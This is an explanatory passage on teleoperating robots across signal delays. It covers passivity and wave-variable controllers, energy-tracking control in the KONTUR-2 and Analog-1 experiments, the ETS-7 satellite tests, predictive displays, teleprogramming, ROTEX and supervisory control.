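The act-and-wait controller was faster than the ordinary one but also more sensitive to errors in the expected delay. In this model, doubling the vehicle's speed has the same effect on stability as doubling the delay, because both double the distance it covers before a correction arrives. With its best gains, the ordinary controller stayed stable until speed times delay reached about 2.5 times the expected value. The act-and-wait controller became unstable at about 1.35 times the expected value when it steered for as long as it waited. Shorter periods of steering raised this limit, but never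 above 2 times the expected value.

The study used an automatic controller, so it does not show how well a human driver would cope with steering that switches on and off. The vehicle also travelled 2.5 metres during each wait before it could steer again. Waiting is much safer for an arm that stays still than for a car moving in traffic.

### What the simple model leaves out

The shower equation assumes that a command immediately changes how fast the error shrinks. A heavy arm or vehicle has inertia, so a command produces a force, which gradually changes the speed, which gradually changes the position. If there is no friction and the controller pushes in proportion to the position error alone, the machine swings back and forth forever even without a delay. Any delay makes the swings grow, however low the gain, so K × T < π/2 is not a safety rule for real machines. The controller must also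 take account of speed, so that it begins braking before the machine reaches its target.

The equation also assumes a constant delay, while a network may deliver one picture in half a second and the next in two seconds. *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* (2026) reviews stability tests for varying delays. One test guarantees stability if K times the longest delay stays below 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37. This limit is stricter than the 1.57 for a constant delay, and an operator can't apply it knowing only the average delay.

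Real machines also have limits on speed and force. A shower cannot deliver water hotter than its boiler makes it, so the temperature swings would eventually stop growing, though the water might still keep returning to a scalding temperature. A robot arm may break something before it reaches its own limits.

The surroundings can change while a command is on its way. The gain may jump when an arm moves from open space to a hard surface, so a setting that worked a moment earlier can become unstable. Objects can also move by themselves. If a loose part drifts 5 centimetres during each wait, an operator who aims at its last visible position will keep missing by 5 centimetres, even with perfectly accurate movements.

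## Keeping force feedback stable and what it costs

When an arm keeps bouncing off a wall even though its operator is trying to stop it, the energy comes from the motors in the handle and the arm, since the wall supplies none. To keep force feedback stable, a controller has to limit how much of that energy reaches the operator and the wall.

### How a delay adds energy

Suppose the remote arm rests against a springy wall, which pushes back with 10 newtons when the arm presses 1 centimetre into it. The arm copies the handle's movement, the handle's motor reproduces the force on the arm, and the round trip takes 1 second. The operator pushes the handle forward 1 centimetre in half a second. No force has come back yet, so the push takes no work. The operator holds the handle still until the full 10 newtons arrive, then lets it slide back to its starting point, again in half a second. The force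 at the handle doesn't start to fall until a second after the handle starts moving back, so the handle pushes with 10 newtons the whole way and does 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 joules of work on the operator's hand.

Without a delay, the operator would have put in 0.05 joules on the way forward and got the same amount back on the way out. With the delay, the operator puts in nothing and gets 0.1 joules, while the wall ends as it began. The handle's motor supplies this surplus energy, which drives the bouncing, and will supply it again on the next round.

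Engineers had tried to suppress the bouncing with damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Slotine and Niemeyer note in their patent *Telerobotic system* (1993) that heavy damping slowed the system's response and still did not guarantee stability.

### Passivity

A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it held at the start plus what it has received. Springs and levers are passive. Two passive systems joined together form another passive system, because whatever energy one gives out, the other receives. Without energy from outside, the pair's swings cannot keep growing.

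Passivity is useful to an engineer who doesn't know what the arm will touch. Lee and Spong (2005), in *Passive Bilateral Control of Teleoperators under Constant Time-Delay*, point out that a passive teleoperation system stays stable with any passive operator and any passive surroundings, such as a rubber or steel wall. Passivity also limits the damage the arm can do, because the arm can release only a limited amount of energy.

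The weak point is the link between the two ends. Let Fₕ be the force with which the handle resists the operator and vₕ the handle's velocity, and let Fᵣ and vᵣ be the force and velocity that drive the remote arm. Power is force times velocity. The energy in the link at time t is therefore what has entered at the handle minus what has left at the arm:

E(t) = ∫ (Fₕvₕ − Fᵣvᵣ) dτ, from 0 to t

If the link starts with no stored energy, it is passive as long as E never falls below zero. In the example, one round brings E to −0.1 joules.

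### Sending waves

Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, found a way to make the link passive for any constant delay. They used scattering theory, which describes a signal on an electrical line as one wave travelling out and another travelling back. Their controller makes the link behave like a lossless cable, which delays every signal but never gives out more energy than it has received. They tried it on a single-axis hand controller. A follow-up paper in 1992, *Asymptotic Stability for Force Reflecting Teleoperators with Time Delay*, notes that nobody had yet proved the whole system stable, and gives a proof that also covers arms with many joints.

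Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, developed the idea further with wave variables. Instead of sending velocity one way and force the other, each end combines the two:

u = (bv + F) / √(2b)

w = (bv − F) / √(2b)

The wave u travels from the handle to the arm, and the wave w travels back. The engineer chooses the wave impedance b, a positive number with units of damping (force per unit of velocity).

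Squaring both waves and subtracting gives:

u² − w² = [(bv + F)² − (bv − F)²] / (2b) = 4bvF / (2b) = 2Fv

The power is therefore Fv = ½u² − ½w². The outgoing wave carries ½u² towards the arm and the returning wave carries ½w² towards the handle. Neither can be negative because both are squares.

Now suppose that u takes T₁ seconds to reach the arm and w takes T₂ seconds to return, so that T₁ + T₂ = T. The wave that arrives at each end is a copy of the wave that left the other end:

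uᵣ(t) = uₕ(t − T₁) and wₕ(t) = wᵣ(t − T₂)

Putting the waves into the expression for E gives:

E(t) = ½ ∫ (uₕ² − uᵣ²) dτ + ½ ∫ (wᵣ² − wₕ²) dτ, from 0 to t

In the first integral, everything that has already arrived at the arm cancels against the same wave leaving the handle, so only the last T₁ seconds of uₕ remain. In the second, only the last T₂ seconds of wᵣ remain:

E(t) = ½ ∫ uₕ² dτ over the last T₁ seconds + ½ ∫ wᵣ² dτ over the last T₂ seconds

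Both terms are zero or positive, so E is never negative. The link stores the energy of the waves in transit and adds none. This holds for a delay of any length, and the controller doesn't need to know how long the delay is.

The operator notices the change immediately. The handle's computer calculates the force from the returning wave as Fₕ = bvₕ − √(2b) × wₕ. Before any wave has returned, wₕ is zero, so the handle resists with a force of bvₕ. If b is 20 newtons per metre per second, pushing the handle 1 centimetre in half a second now takes 0.4 newtons and 0.004 joules of work. The arm can receive no more energy than this from the push, which is enough to press it at most 2.8 millimetres into the springy wall. This removes the free energy, but the arm no longer follows the hand exactly.

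Waves can also reflect at the ends of the link, as sound does from a wall. A reflected wave reaches the operator as a force unrelated to the remote object, and repeated reflections make the handle oscillate. Slotine and Niemeyer reduced these reflections by adjusting the controller at each end so that its resistance matched b. They could match the remote end for free movement, but not the operator's end if its motor only reproduced the returning force.

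The proof assumes that the delay is constant and that both the surroundings and the operator are passive, but a real job may break these assumptions. A wall is passive, but a spinning motor or a beating heart is not. Muscles can also supply energy, though engineers usually accept, on the basis of experiments, that a person holding a handle behaves passively.

### When the delay varies

On a busy network the delay varies, so the cancellation in the proof fails. If the outward delay grows by 0.3 seconds every second, a stretch of wave that took 1 second to send takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.43 seconds to arrive. Its height is the same, so it delivers 43 per cent more energy than the sender put in. When the delay shrinks, the wave arrives compressed and delivers less energy, which is safe.

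Lozano, Chopra and Spong, in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay*, repair the proof by multiplying each arriving wave by a gain f, chosen so that:

f² ≤ 1 − dT₁/dt

The same rule applies to T₂ on the return path. For a delay that grows by 0.3 seconds per second, f must be at most √0.7, or about 0.84, to remove the surplus energy. In simulations of a steadily growing delay, the uncorrected system became unstable even when the arm touched nothing, and the forces grew without limit when it met a rigid wall. With the gain, motion and forces stayed bounded. The method needs an upper limit on how fast the delay can grow, and a fixed gain set for the worst case weakens the signal even when the delay is steady.

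In *Bilateral Teleoperation over the Internet*, Chopra, Spong and colleagues tested the repair on two motor-driven paddles, with a delay that rose and fell at a rate of 0.3 seconds per second. The system stayed stable, but the remote paddle swung about as the delay fell and ended up permanently out of line with the other one. The waves carry velocity information, so distortion in one stretch of the signal leaves a position error that later waves do not correct. Sending the position as well made the error shrink to zero in the tests, though the researchers could not prove a limit on it. The paddles moved freely throughout, so the experiment does not show how well the repair works during contact.

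Another approach is to count the energy directly. The handle's computer multiplies force by velocity to track the energy the operator puts in, and sends the running total with each command. The arm's computer compares this total with the energy the arm has given out, and slows the arm before it can give out more. A matching count in the other direction protects the operator. Because the total put in can only rise, an old total is never too high. A late or lost message can therefore only make the computer slow the arm sooner, and the engineer doesn't need a formula for how the delay varies.

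Russian and German researchers used this method in the KONTUR-2 experiments, in which astronauts on the International Space Station felt the forces on robots on the ground. According to *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), the link had a delay of 20 to 30 milliseconds, and the method worked despite lost data and uneven timing, even with delays of up to 1 second.

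### What the operator can still feel

Transparency is how faithfully the operator feels the remote object. With perfect transparency, a hard surface feels hard and an arm moving through empty space feels weightless. Delay makes every sensation late, and the methods that keep the link passive also change the sensation itself.

Two extreme cases show how much a wave link changes it, leaving out the weight and controllers of the arm. If the arm is against a rigid wall, vᵣ is zero and the returning wave is the outgoing one with its sign reversed. Substituting this into the wave equations gives:

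Fₕ(t) = Fₕ(t − T) + b × [vₕ(t) + vₕ(t − T)]

At a steady velocity v, the force on the handle rises by 2bv every T seconds. The handle moves forward by vT in that time, so the wall feels like a spring with a stiffness of 2b/T, however hard it really is.

If the arm moves freely, Fᵣ is zero and the returning wave is an exact copy of the outgoing one, which gives:

Fₕ(t) + Fₕ(t − T) = b × [vₕ(t) − vₕ(t − T)]

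At a steady acceleration a, the right side equals b × aT and the force is (bT/2) × a. The operator feels a mass of bT/2 even though the arm is touching nothing.

The table applies both formulas with b set to 20 newtons per metre per second. The last column shows how far the operator must push the handle against a rigid wall to feel 1 newton, which is roughly the weight of an apple.

| Link | T | Mass felt in free movement | Handle travel to feel 1 newton from a rigid wall |
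|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, direct | 0.02 s | 0.2 kg | 0.5 mm |
| Low orbit, through a fast relay | 0.85 s | 8.5 kg | 2.1 cm |
| Moon, direct | 2.6 s | 26 kg | 6.5 cm |
| Low orbit, through slow relays | 7 s | 70 kg | 17.5 cm |
| Mars, example distance | 20 min | 12,000 kg | 30 m |

Raising b makes the wall feel harder, but it makes the free arm feel heavier in the same proportion. Slotine and Niemeyer describe b as a setting the operator can adjust, lower for fast movement with a poor sense of touch or higher for slow movement with a good one. Adjusting b cannot undo the effect of the delay. In one experiment that Imaida and colleagues cite, the researchers did not test their passive controllers at a delay of 1 second, because the stiffness was so low that performance was already very poor.

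The same trade-off arises without waves. Lee and Spong designed a passive controller that connects the handle and the arm through a simulated spring and damper. Because it sends positions directly, it also realigns the two after free movement. But to stay passive, the damping has to equal the spring's stiffness multiplied by the round-trip delay T. With a spring of 100 newtons per metre and a delay of 2 seconds each way, the damping is 400 newton-seconds per metre, so moving the handle at 1 centimetre per second takes 4 newtons. In their simulation with that delay, contact with a wall was stable, but the force on the handle jumped whenever the operator began to move. A weaker spring would have allowed less damping, but the operator would have felt the wall more faintly.

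### Seven seconds to a satellite

Controlling the ETS-7 arm from the ground in November 1999 was a useful test of how much a person can still feel through a long delay. Imaida and colleagues chose a spring-and-damper controller because, unlike a wave link, it does not make the arm feel heavier as the delay grows. They had six radio sessions, each with about 30 minutes of usable time. The delay differed between sessions but hardly changed within a session, so their assumption of a constant delay was reasonable.

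The operators did four tasks with screens blocking their view of the camera pictures. In some runs they had force feedback. In others the handle gave no force, and a bar graph showed the forces on the arm. They could also see the graph in some of the force-feedback runs.

| Task | With force feedback | With the graph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Press on a surface with a set pattern of force | Reached the right force faster and more accurately | Slower and less accurate |
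| Follow a hidden curved slope while pressing with 5 newtons | Faster, with a steadier force | The arm sometimes lost contact, and the researchers had to shorten the route |
| Put a peg into a hole | Found the hole accurately, but reported reaching the bottom 15 to 18 seconds late | Reported the bottom 5 seconds late, and pressed less against the sides |
| Slide a handle along a track of unknown direction | Finished | Ran out of time halfway |

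Force feedback was best at conveying shape and direction. Operators were confident about the slope and the track after moving the handle only a little, whereas with the graph they were still unsure at the end. Force feedback conveyed sudden events poorly. Operators were late to report that the peg had reached the bottom, which Imaida and colleagues attribute to the weak spring in the controller, because it turned a firm stop into a gradual push. Operators also pressed harder against the sides of the hole with force feedback, apparently because they used those forces as a guide, while the graph made them move more carefully.

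The comparison has two weaknesses. One practised operator did most of the runs, and the graph was noisy because the researchers had not filtered its data, so a better graph might have narrowed the gap. The experiment does show that people can do some contact tasks by touch alone with a delay of 7 seconds, and even a novice managed the sliding task. Imaida and colleagues do not claim that working this way is practical. They point out that engineers could cut the delay to 1 or 2 seconds or less, and they thought this a better use of effort than coping with a 7-second delay.

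### An astronaut and a rover

Twenty years later, the Analog-1 experiment tested force feedback with a shorter delay and a longer, more varied task. In November 2019 the astronaut Luca Parmitano, aboard the International Space Station, controlled a rover in a hangar in the Netherlands that stood in for the Moon. *ANALOG-1 ISS* (Wormnes, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a handle that could move and turn in every direction and reproduced the forces on the rover's gripper. To keep steady in weightlessness, Parmitano held a second, fixed handle with a button. If a strong push from the first handle made him let go of the second, the button sprang up and the rover's arm stopped taking commands.

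The station was only about 400 kilometres up, but the signals travelled through high relay satellites to Texas and then by cable across the Atlantic, according to ESA's *Ground-based rover's touch shared with astronaut in space*. *Exploring planet geology through force-feedback telemanipulation from orbit* (Panzirsch, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) reports a steady round-trip delay of 770 to 850 milliseconds, with 1.27 per cent of data packets lost. Just after the test, the German Aerospace Center, DLR (2019), described a less regular link, with an average delay of 800 milliseconds and outliers of up to 3 seconds.

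According to Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon*, the controller tracked the energy the astronaut put in by adding up force times velocity. When the gripper hit a rock, pushing on would have taken more energy than the astronaut had supplied, so the controller slowed the arm at once, without waiting for a command. About 0.85 seconds after sending the movement, Parmitano felt the rock and could decide whether to push harder. Until then, the computer at the arm handled the impact. Panzirsch and colleagues report that the method kept the arm stable without making it slower or less accurate in position, an improvement on earlier designs, which used heavily damped handles.

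Parmitano drove about 150 metres, examined three sites and collected two rocks from each in 70 minutes, without having practised on the course. He rated his control of the rover highly. The test was easier than driving on the Moon would be, because the floor was flat concrete and red cones marked the route. Wormnes and colleagues report no comparable run without force feedback or with an operator on the ground, so the session cannot show how much force feedback or operating from orbit helped.

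The delay doesn't seem to be what limited the pace. The geologists discussed which rock to take and passed their choice to Parmitano through a single contact person, as the station's rules require. He tended to wait for their guidance instead of exploring with the arm. The cameras often showed too little detail to tell the rocks apart. Wormnes and colleagues think the work would clearly have gone faster if Parmitano had talked directly with the geologists.

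Aaron Pereira of DLR, whose team designed the controller, told ESA that it should also work well with longer delays. Panzirsch, Singh and colleagues tested force feedback with a 3-second delay, slightly longer than a direct link to the Moon would have, and called the results highly promising (*Safe Interactions and Kinesthetic Feedback in High Performance Earth-To-Moon Teleoperation*, 2020). The wider research programme behind Analog-1 was more cautious. According to eoPortal's *ISS Utilization*, it reserved full force feedback for links with little delay and planned to send robots more general commands when the delay reached several seconds.

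### Minutes of delay

The proof for wave variables holds for a delay of any length, including the 20 minutes of the Mars example. But with the settings in the table, the handle would feel like a 12-tonne mass, and the operator would have to push it 30 metres to feel 1 newton from a rigid wall. Raising b tenfold would cut the distance to 3 metres but increase the mass to 120 tonnes. With Lee and Spong's controller and the same spring as before, moving the handle at 1 centimetre a second would take 1,200 newtons, about the weight of a 120-kilogram person.

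Counting energy can avoid the heavy handle, but it doesn't shorten the wait. If the arm slows down at each unexpected contact until the operator has felt it and pushed on, each contact adds a 20-minute wait. A peg that touches the surface, then the rim of the hole, then the bottom would require an hour of waiting, which makes this a form of move-and-wait. The operator would also feel each contact 10 minutes after it happened, by which time a loose rock could have rolled away. Forces calculated from a local model of the site could reach the operator's hand at once, but they would be predictions. A passive link can keep the arm stable however long the delay, but it can't help the operator react in time to catch a rock that is slipping out of the gripper.

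## Predicting the remote scene

Operators waiting for the picture to catch up already know roughly what it will show, because the arm is carrying out commands they have just sent. A computer can predict the result more precisely than a driver can through the "mental gymnastics" Adams described. A predictive display uses that prediction to show where the remote machine should be once the commands already sent have taken effect.

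### Drawing ahead of the video

*Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes how such a display works. When the operator moves the control, the same signal goes to the remote arm and to a computer model of the arm at the operator's desk. The model responds at once, and the computer draws it as a line figure over the delayed video. With a round-trip delay of 3 seconds, the line figure reaches the target while the arm in the video is still at its starting point. The real arm arrives about 1.5 seconds after the line figure, and the video shows it arriving after 3 seconds. If the operator pauses for at least one round trip, the arm in the video moves into line with the figure. Any gap that remains means the model is wrong.

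The display lets the operator steer continuously because the loop through the eye, hand and model has no signal delay. The operator has to wait only when checking the model against the video. In a later review, Sheridan notes that this saves several rounds of moving and waiting.

Sheridan's 1984 paper states that the display cut completion times by 50 to 150 per cent at delays of 1 to 3 seconds. A completion time can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the figures most likely mean that jobs took 50 to 150 per cent longer without the display than with it. A job that takes 10 seconds with the display would then take 15 to 25 seconds without it, so the display would save 33 to 60 per cent of the time.

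Sheridan and Ferrell's rule for waiting times makes a saving of that size plausible. In the earlier example, a 5-second task with four waits took 17.8 seconds at a 3-second delay. If the display removes three of the waits, the task takes 5 + 3.2 = 8.2 seconds, which is 54 per cent less.

In *The phantom robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drew a detailed image of the arm over a still camera view. The overlay significantly improved performance while the arm was moving freely in a simple tapping task with a long delay. They concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereo picture. A single flat view hides errors in depth, as Black's students found.

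Penin and Matsumoto warn that drawing the prediction over the video stresses operators when the two match poorly, and that a good match is hard to maintain for every movement and camera angle. By the time of their survey, most systems showed the prediction and the video on separate screens.

### Free movement and contact

An arm moving through empty space is easy to predict, because the model needs little more than the lengths of the arm's sections, the angles of its joints and the commands. Penin and Matsumoto say that space arms move so slowly that a model can usually ignore their inertia. Some error remains because slack joints, bending and changes in temperature shift the hand away from the position the joint sensors indicate.

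Vehicles are harder to predict because their wheels slip. Each new picture gives the model a new starting point, so the error builds up only over the distance the vehicle covers during one round trip of the signal. Adams's lunar vehicle covered nearly 4 metres in that time, so 10 per cent slip would put the prediction about 40 centimetres out. A rover that drove at 4 centimetres a second through a 20-minute delay would cover 48 metres, and the same slip would put the prediction 4.8 metres out. The display also can't show ground that no camera has seen, so it can't help a driver avoid a hole behind the next ridge.

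Contact depends on friction, stiffness and the exact positions of surfaces, and a small error in any of these can change the outcome. A peg that is a millimetre out of line jams instead of sliding in. Loose or flexible material is even harder to predict. Kotoku, Takamune and colleagues had operators wrap a wire around two posts through a time delay, and found the effects of flexible parts difficult to estimate.

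Predicted forces can still help. Penin and Matsumoto describe tests by Buzan at MIT in which operators grasped and fitted simulated objects with delays of 2 to 4 seconds. The predictions substantially improved performance, and predicted forces mattered most when the operator could see little. Buzan also tried applying the predicted force to the hand on the control and the real, delayed force to the other hand. Operators could use both forces only with special training, and each task involved movement along a single direction.

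### An object two centimetres out of place

Suppose a box stands 2 centimetres closer to the arm than the model shows, and signals take 3 seconds each way. The operator moves the arm towards the box at 1 centimetre a second and intends to stop when the arm touches it. The table shows the movement from the moment the drawn arm passes the box's true position, leaving out the operator's reaction time.

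| Time | On the operator's screen | At the remote site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drawn arm is 2 cm from the drawn box | The real arm is 3 cm from the real box |
| 2 s | The drawn arm touches the drawn box, and the operator stops | The real arm is 1 cm from the box |
| 3 s | Everything looks right | The arm touches the box and keeps moving |
| 5 s | Everything looks right | The arm stops, 2 cm too far forward |
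| 6 s | The first sign of contact arrives, and the operator orders a retreat | The arm is still pressing |
| 9 s | The video shows the arm still pressing | The arm begins to retreat |

If the box is as stiff as the wall in the earlier example, at 10 newtons per centimetre, the arm presses on it with 20 newtons for 4 seconds. A box ten times as stiff would raise the force to 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram load, unless something slipped or broke first.

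Pausing to compare the drawing with the video might not have revealed the mistake, because the drawn arm matches the real arm exactly and only the box is in the wrong place. If the camera points along the line of movement from 2 metres away, an error of 2 centimetres changes the apparent size of the box by only 1 per cent.

If the box were 2 centimetres farther away instead, the gripper would close on nothing. The operator would see the simulated gripper pick up the box and carry it off, and might begin the next job before the delayed video showed that the real box had not moved.

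The remote arm can prevent most of this harm by making what engineers call a guarded move, in which it stops when it senses a force. With a limit of 2 newtons, it would press only 2 millimetres into the springy box. To find a box that is farther away than expected, the command must also let the arm continue past the expected position, perhaps by 3 centimetres, until it touches something. The arm's own sensors then determine where it stops, and its position on contact shows where the box is.

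### Teleprogramming

Guarded moves were central to teleprogramming, a method from the University of Pennsylvania. The operator works in a simulation, and a computer turns the operator's movements into instructions for the remote arm. In *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* (1991), Paul, Funda and colleagues used a small industrial robot as the operator's handle. When the simulated arm touched a simulated object, the handle's motors pushed back without delay, so the operator could feel along the side of a box and into its corner.

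For that movement, the computer would produce three instructions. The arm should first move to the point where contact occurred in the simulation, while monitoring the force. When it senses a force, it should then press against the surface and yield to its shape. Finally, it should slide along the surface until a force from another side marks the corner. The computer sends these instructions over the link instead of a continuous stream of positions, and the remote arm uses its sensors to detect when each step is complete.

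The 1991 design copied the operator's force into the instructions. In a later report with the same title, Paul, Lindsay and colleagues (1993) instead had the remote arm set its own force limits and detect contact from running averages of its sensor readings, so that it could work with hard or soft objects. The arm had enough information to work alone for one round trip of the signal.

The instructions contained no "if this happens, do that" branches. Paul and colleagues argued that no programmer can foresee everything that may go wrong, especially since every correction can also go wrong. When the arm met a problem it couldn't handle, it stopped and sent back a record of its movements and forces. The simulation then returned to the point where the arm got stuck. By 1993 the operator could also feel a replay of the movements that led to the error, before trying something else.

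With a delay of about 3 seconds, the system explored a box and ran for up to 30 minutes at a time. Penin and Matsumoto report that most of its problems came from contact effects that the simulation left out. Slicing through a thermal blanket, the insulating cover of a spacecraft, required more independence, so Paul and colleagues gave the arm a controller that ran the cut by itself and involved the operator only when its rules of behaviour conflicted.

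A simulation also lets the operator work at a different pace from the arm. Penin and Matsumoto describe a system by Conway and colleagues in which the operator could speed through easy parts, slow down for hard ones, and try several paths before sending one, much as rover teams check their plans in simulation. The operator could also call a halt and recover from errors. However, the test covered only the easy case of movement without contact, in which a simulated arm moved over a set of squares with a 4-second delay.

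### ROTEX

The ROTEX flight of 1993 used prediction to control a robot arm in orbit. According to Penin and Matsumoto, operators on the ground worked with a simulation of both the arm and its sensors. They guided the simulated arm by pushing and twisting a control that measured force, commanding only the arm's rough movement.

Each command sent over the link described a path relative to nearby objects and included the sensor readings the arm should expect along it. The real arm compared these with its own readings of force, distance and contact, and corrected the fine movement itself. With the misplaced box, a distance sensor that should read 5 centimetres would read 3. The arm could then correct its path by 2 centimetres before touching anything, whereas a guarded move reveals the error only on contact.

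The ROTEX team also caught a free-floating object. Their software estimated the object's current position from old data using a Kalman filter, which combines a model of how something moves with imperfect measurements of its position. This works for a floating object because it drifts steadily until something touches it. Penin and Matsumoto point out that such estimates fail in ordinary contact, where the behaviour changes too much to specify in advance.

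ROTEX is stronger evidence than most experiments in the survey because the arm did several real tasks in space despite a long delay. But the method needed a very detailed model of the surroundings, the sensors and the arm's automatic behaviour, so it is better suited to equipment that engineers have measured beforehand than to unexplored ground.

### Touching a model that changes

In model-mediated control, the operator sees and feels, without delay, a model built from the remote machine's sensor data. Vagvolgyi, Pryor and colleagues explain in *Scene Modeling and Augmented Virtuality Interface for Telerobotic Satellite Servicing* that the operator sends movement and force commands to the remote controller, which carries out only those consistent with the model. The remote machine sends back data for updating the model.

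The operator feels forces from a computer in the same room, so a hard wall can feel hard at any delay, which isn't possible with a wave link. But the model must still change when new data arrive. If the computer moved the springy wall by 2 centimetres while the operator was pressing on it, the force would jump by 20 newtons. A gradual change avoids the jolt but leaves the operator touching a wall in the wrong place for longer.

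Vagvolgyi and colleagues tested a related system on the ground for a planned NASA mission to refuel a satellite, with expected delays of 2 to 7 seconds. To reach the fuel valves, the robot would have to cut through a soft insulating cover, and its cameras couldn't see one side of it. NASA had judged the cutting too complicated to automate fully.

The satellite's design drawings did not include the cover, so the researchers had to model it from pictures. A person marked the same features in views from at least two angles, and the computer calculated their 3D positions. The operator then worked from any convenient viewpoint, with the delayed camera pictures projected onto the model. The software could gently guide the blade towards the planned cut, but the operator could override it.

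With a simulated delay of 5 seconds, operators using the new set-up took half as long as with the ordinary camera view and aligned the blade 30 per cent better. This was a pilot study, and the two set-ups differed in more than prediction. The new one also gave operators a stereo picture instead of a flat one and let them control the blade's position instead of its speed. The result supports the new set-up as a whole but does not show how much of the gain came from predicting the blade's position. The cameras also could not show errors in the model on the hidden side of the cover.

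### Learning to predict

Computers can also learn to predict from recordings. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) describes methods that forecast the delay itself, including a statistical model for space links and a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, for the internet. A controller can use the forecast to adjust its gain in advance, but the operator's information arrives no sooner.

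Other methods in the survey forecast movement, such as the path of a robot arm. These forecasts can stand in for delayed data while the movement continues in a familiar way. They can't reveal an object that hasn't yet affected the data, so a forecast's accuracy while the robot moves freely is little evidence that it will be accurate when the robot touches something. Farajiparvar and colleagues still considered delay an unsolved problem in 2020, and expected future systems to combine forecasts of the delay, the robot's movement and the operator's intentions.

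A NASA team had already tried predicting the operator's intentions. In *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues describe a system designed for delays of up to 10 seconds. The operator wore a headset and sensor gloves, and reached for handrails in a virtual scene. Software compared the hand's movements with statistical models of four actions: reaching for a horizontal rail, reaching for a vertical rail, opening the hand and closing it. It updated its prediction of the intended action 100 times a second.

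If a prediction was probable enough, the remote robot, a humanoid called Robonaut, could start its own routine for that action before the operator had finished the gesture. The colour or transparency of each rail showed the operator the software's level of confidence, and the operator could move on early if the prediction was correct. The test board held only two rails, one horizontal and one vertical, so the choice was far easier than it would be at a cluttered worksite.

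### Why prediction needs onboard autonomy

Penin and Matsumoto describe a paradox called the Roseborough dilemma. If the model of the remote scene is poor, commands based on it may fail or cause large contact forces. If the model is almost perfect, engineers can program the whole task in advance and don't need a person to steer. The dilemma is a little overstated, since a geologist with a perfect map of a site would still have to choose which rock to study. But it shows that continuous steering through a model is most useful when the model is good and still somewhat wrong.

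The remote machine has to handle the remaining errors itself, because the operator learns of them too late. This requires onboard autonomy, in which a machine makes decisions from its own sensors without waiting for a person. The simplest kind is compliance, in which an arm yields when something pushes on it. Penin and Matsumoto found some form of compliance in almost every design they surveyed, but they note that it can confuse operators who don't fully understand how the arm will behave.

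Hambuchen and colleagues measured the effect of a more capable routine. Robonaut grasped a fixed handrail, either under a person's direct control or by itself. The person worked from camera images, without force feedback. The robot's routine found the rail with stereo cameras, chose a grip and yielded to contact forces.

| Control of the grasp | Total time | Time in contact | Highest force |
|---|---|---|---|
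| Person, no delay | 25 s | 10 s | 117 N |
| Person, 2-second delay | 48 s | 23 s | 137 N |
| Robot's own routine | 35 s | 25 s | 28 N |

The routine was slower than an operator with no delay but faster than one with a 2-second delay, and its highest force was about a fifth of the delayed operator's. This shows that a machine can handle contact gently without a person in the fast control loop, at least for a familiar object, but not that the routine would outperform a person with a good predictive display or force feedback.

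A machine needs more autonomy as the delay grows. With a 6-second delay, Robonaut would complete only part of a 35-second grasp before the operator saw it begin. With a 20-minute delay, it could attempt 34 grasps before the operator saw the first one begin. If each had a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50 per cent. The operator would already have sent the instructions that followed the failed grasp, so the robot would have to recognise the failure and stop by itself.

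## Giving goals instead of movements

Robonaut's operator could tell the robot to grasp an object and leave it to work out the movements. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) proposed working this way whenever the delay is long. Each command then covers more of the work, so the operator waits less often.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

In this proposal, a computer at the remote machine runs a fast loop. It reads the arm's sensors, compares the readings with its current goal and corrects the arm without first sending anything to the operator. The operator runs a slow outer loop, setting a goal, waiting for the result and then setting the next goal. If a block starts to slip, the computer can tighten the grip at once. If the block is stuck to the table, the computer stops the arm, and the operator finds out after the usual delay and decides what to do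 instead.

Only the slow loop, which runs through the operator, contains the long delay. A fast loop with a delay of 0.02 seconds can use 130 times the gain of one with the 2.6-second round-trip delay to the Moon. The operator uses a form of move-and-wait in which each command covers a whole step of the job instead of a single movement.

Ferrell and Sheridan also included a third loop, at the operator's desk, which works much like a predictive display.

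A fully independent robot would need the same sensors and computer as a supervised machine, but it would have to handle almost every difficulty itself. A supervised machine can hand the hard ones back to a person. Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 article in IEEE Spectrum describes early machines of both kinds. At MIT, Ernst had built a computer-controlled hand that felt about for blocks and stacked them or put them in a box. At the Case Institute of Technology, Reswick, Mergler and their students had built a computer-run arm with which a person paralysed in all four limbs could handle tableware. Ferrell and Sheridan call it the first such arm to work under an operator's supervision.

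An operator needs a quick way to state goals, and some goals, such as the angle of a gripper, are easier to show by tilting a handle than to describe in degrees. The researchers therefore combined written commands with movements of a hand control. For example, an operator could give the command "GET (that object)" and indicate the object by hand. Their colleague Barber wrote MANTRAN, a programming language for the arm. Its basic instruction moved the arm in a given direction until a sensor detected contact or the arm had gone a set distance. The operator could name a series of these instructions and then use the name as a single instruction.

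People also make the computer's work easier by dividing a job into steps. Another colleague, Whitney, wrote a program that treated every possible arrangement of the arm and the objects as a point on a map. Each command was a link between two points and had a penalty, which could be higher for pushing a block than for carrying it if a push was more likely to go wrong. The program looked for the route from the present arrangement to the desired one with the lowest total penalty.

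These maps grow very quickly. Suppose a pair of jaws can be open or closed at any position on a 10 by 10 grid, which gives 200 possibilities. Two blocks on the same grid have 100 positions each, so the map has 200 × 100 × 100 = 2 million points. If block B is in the way of block A, a person can see this at a glance and tell the computer to move B first, then A. Each step then involves only the jaws and one block, so its map has 200 × 100 = 20,000 points. The two maps together have 40,000 points, a fiftieth as many as the original.

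### Five tasks in one order

Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, instructing (which Sheridan called teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. Even an order as simple as "pick up the block and place it in the hole" involves all five.

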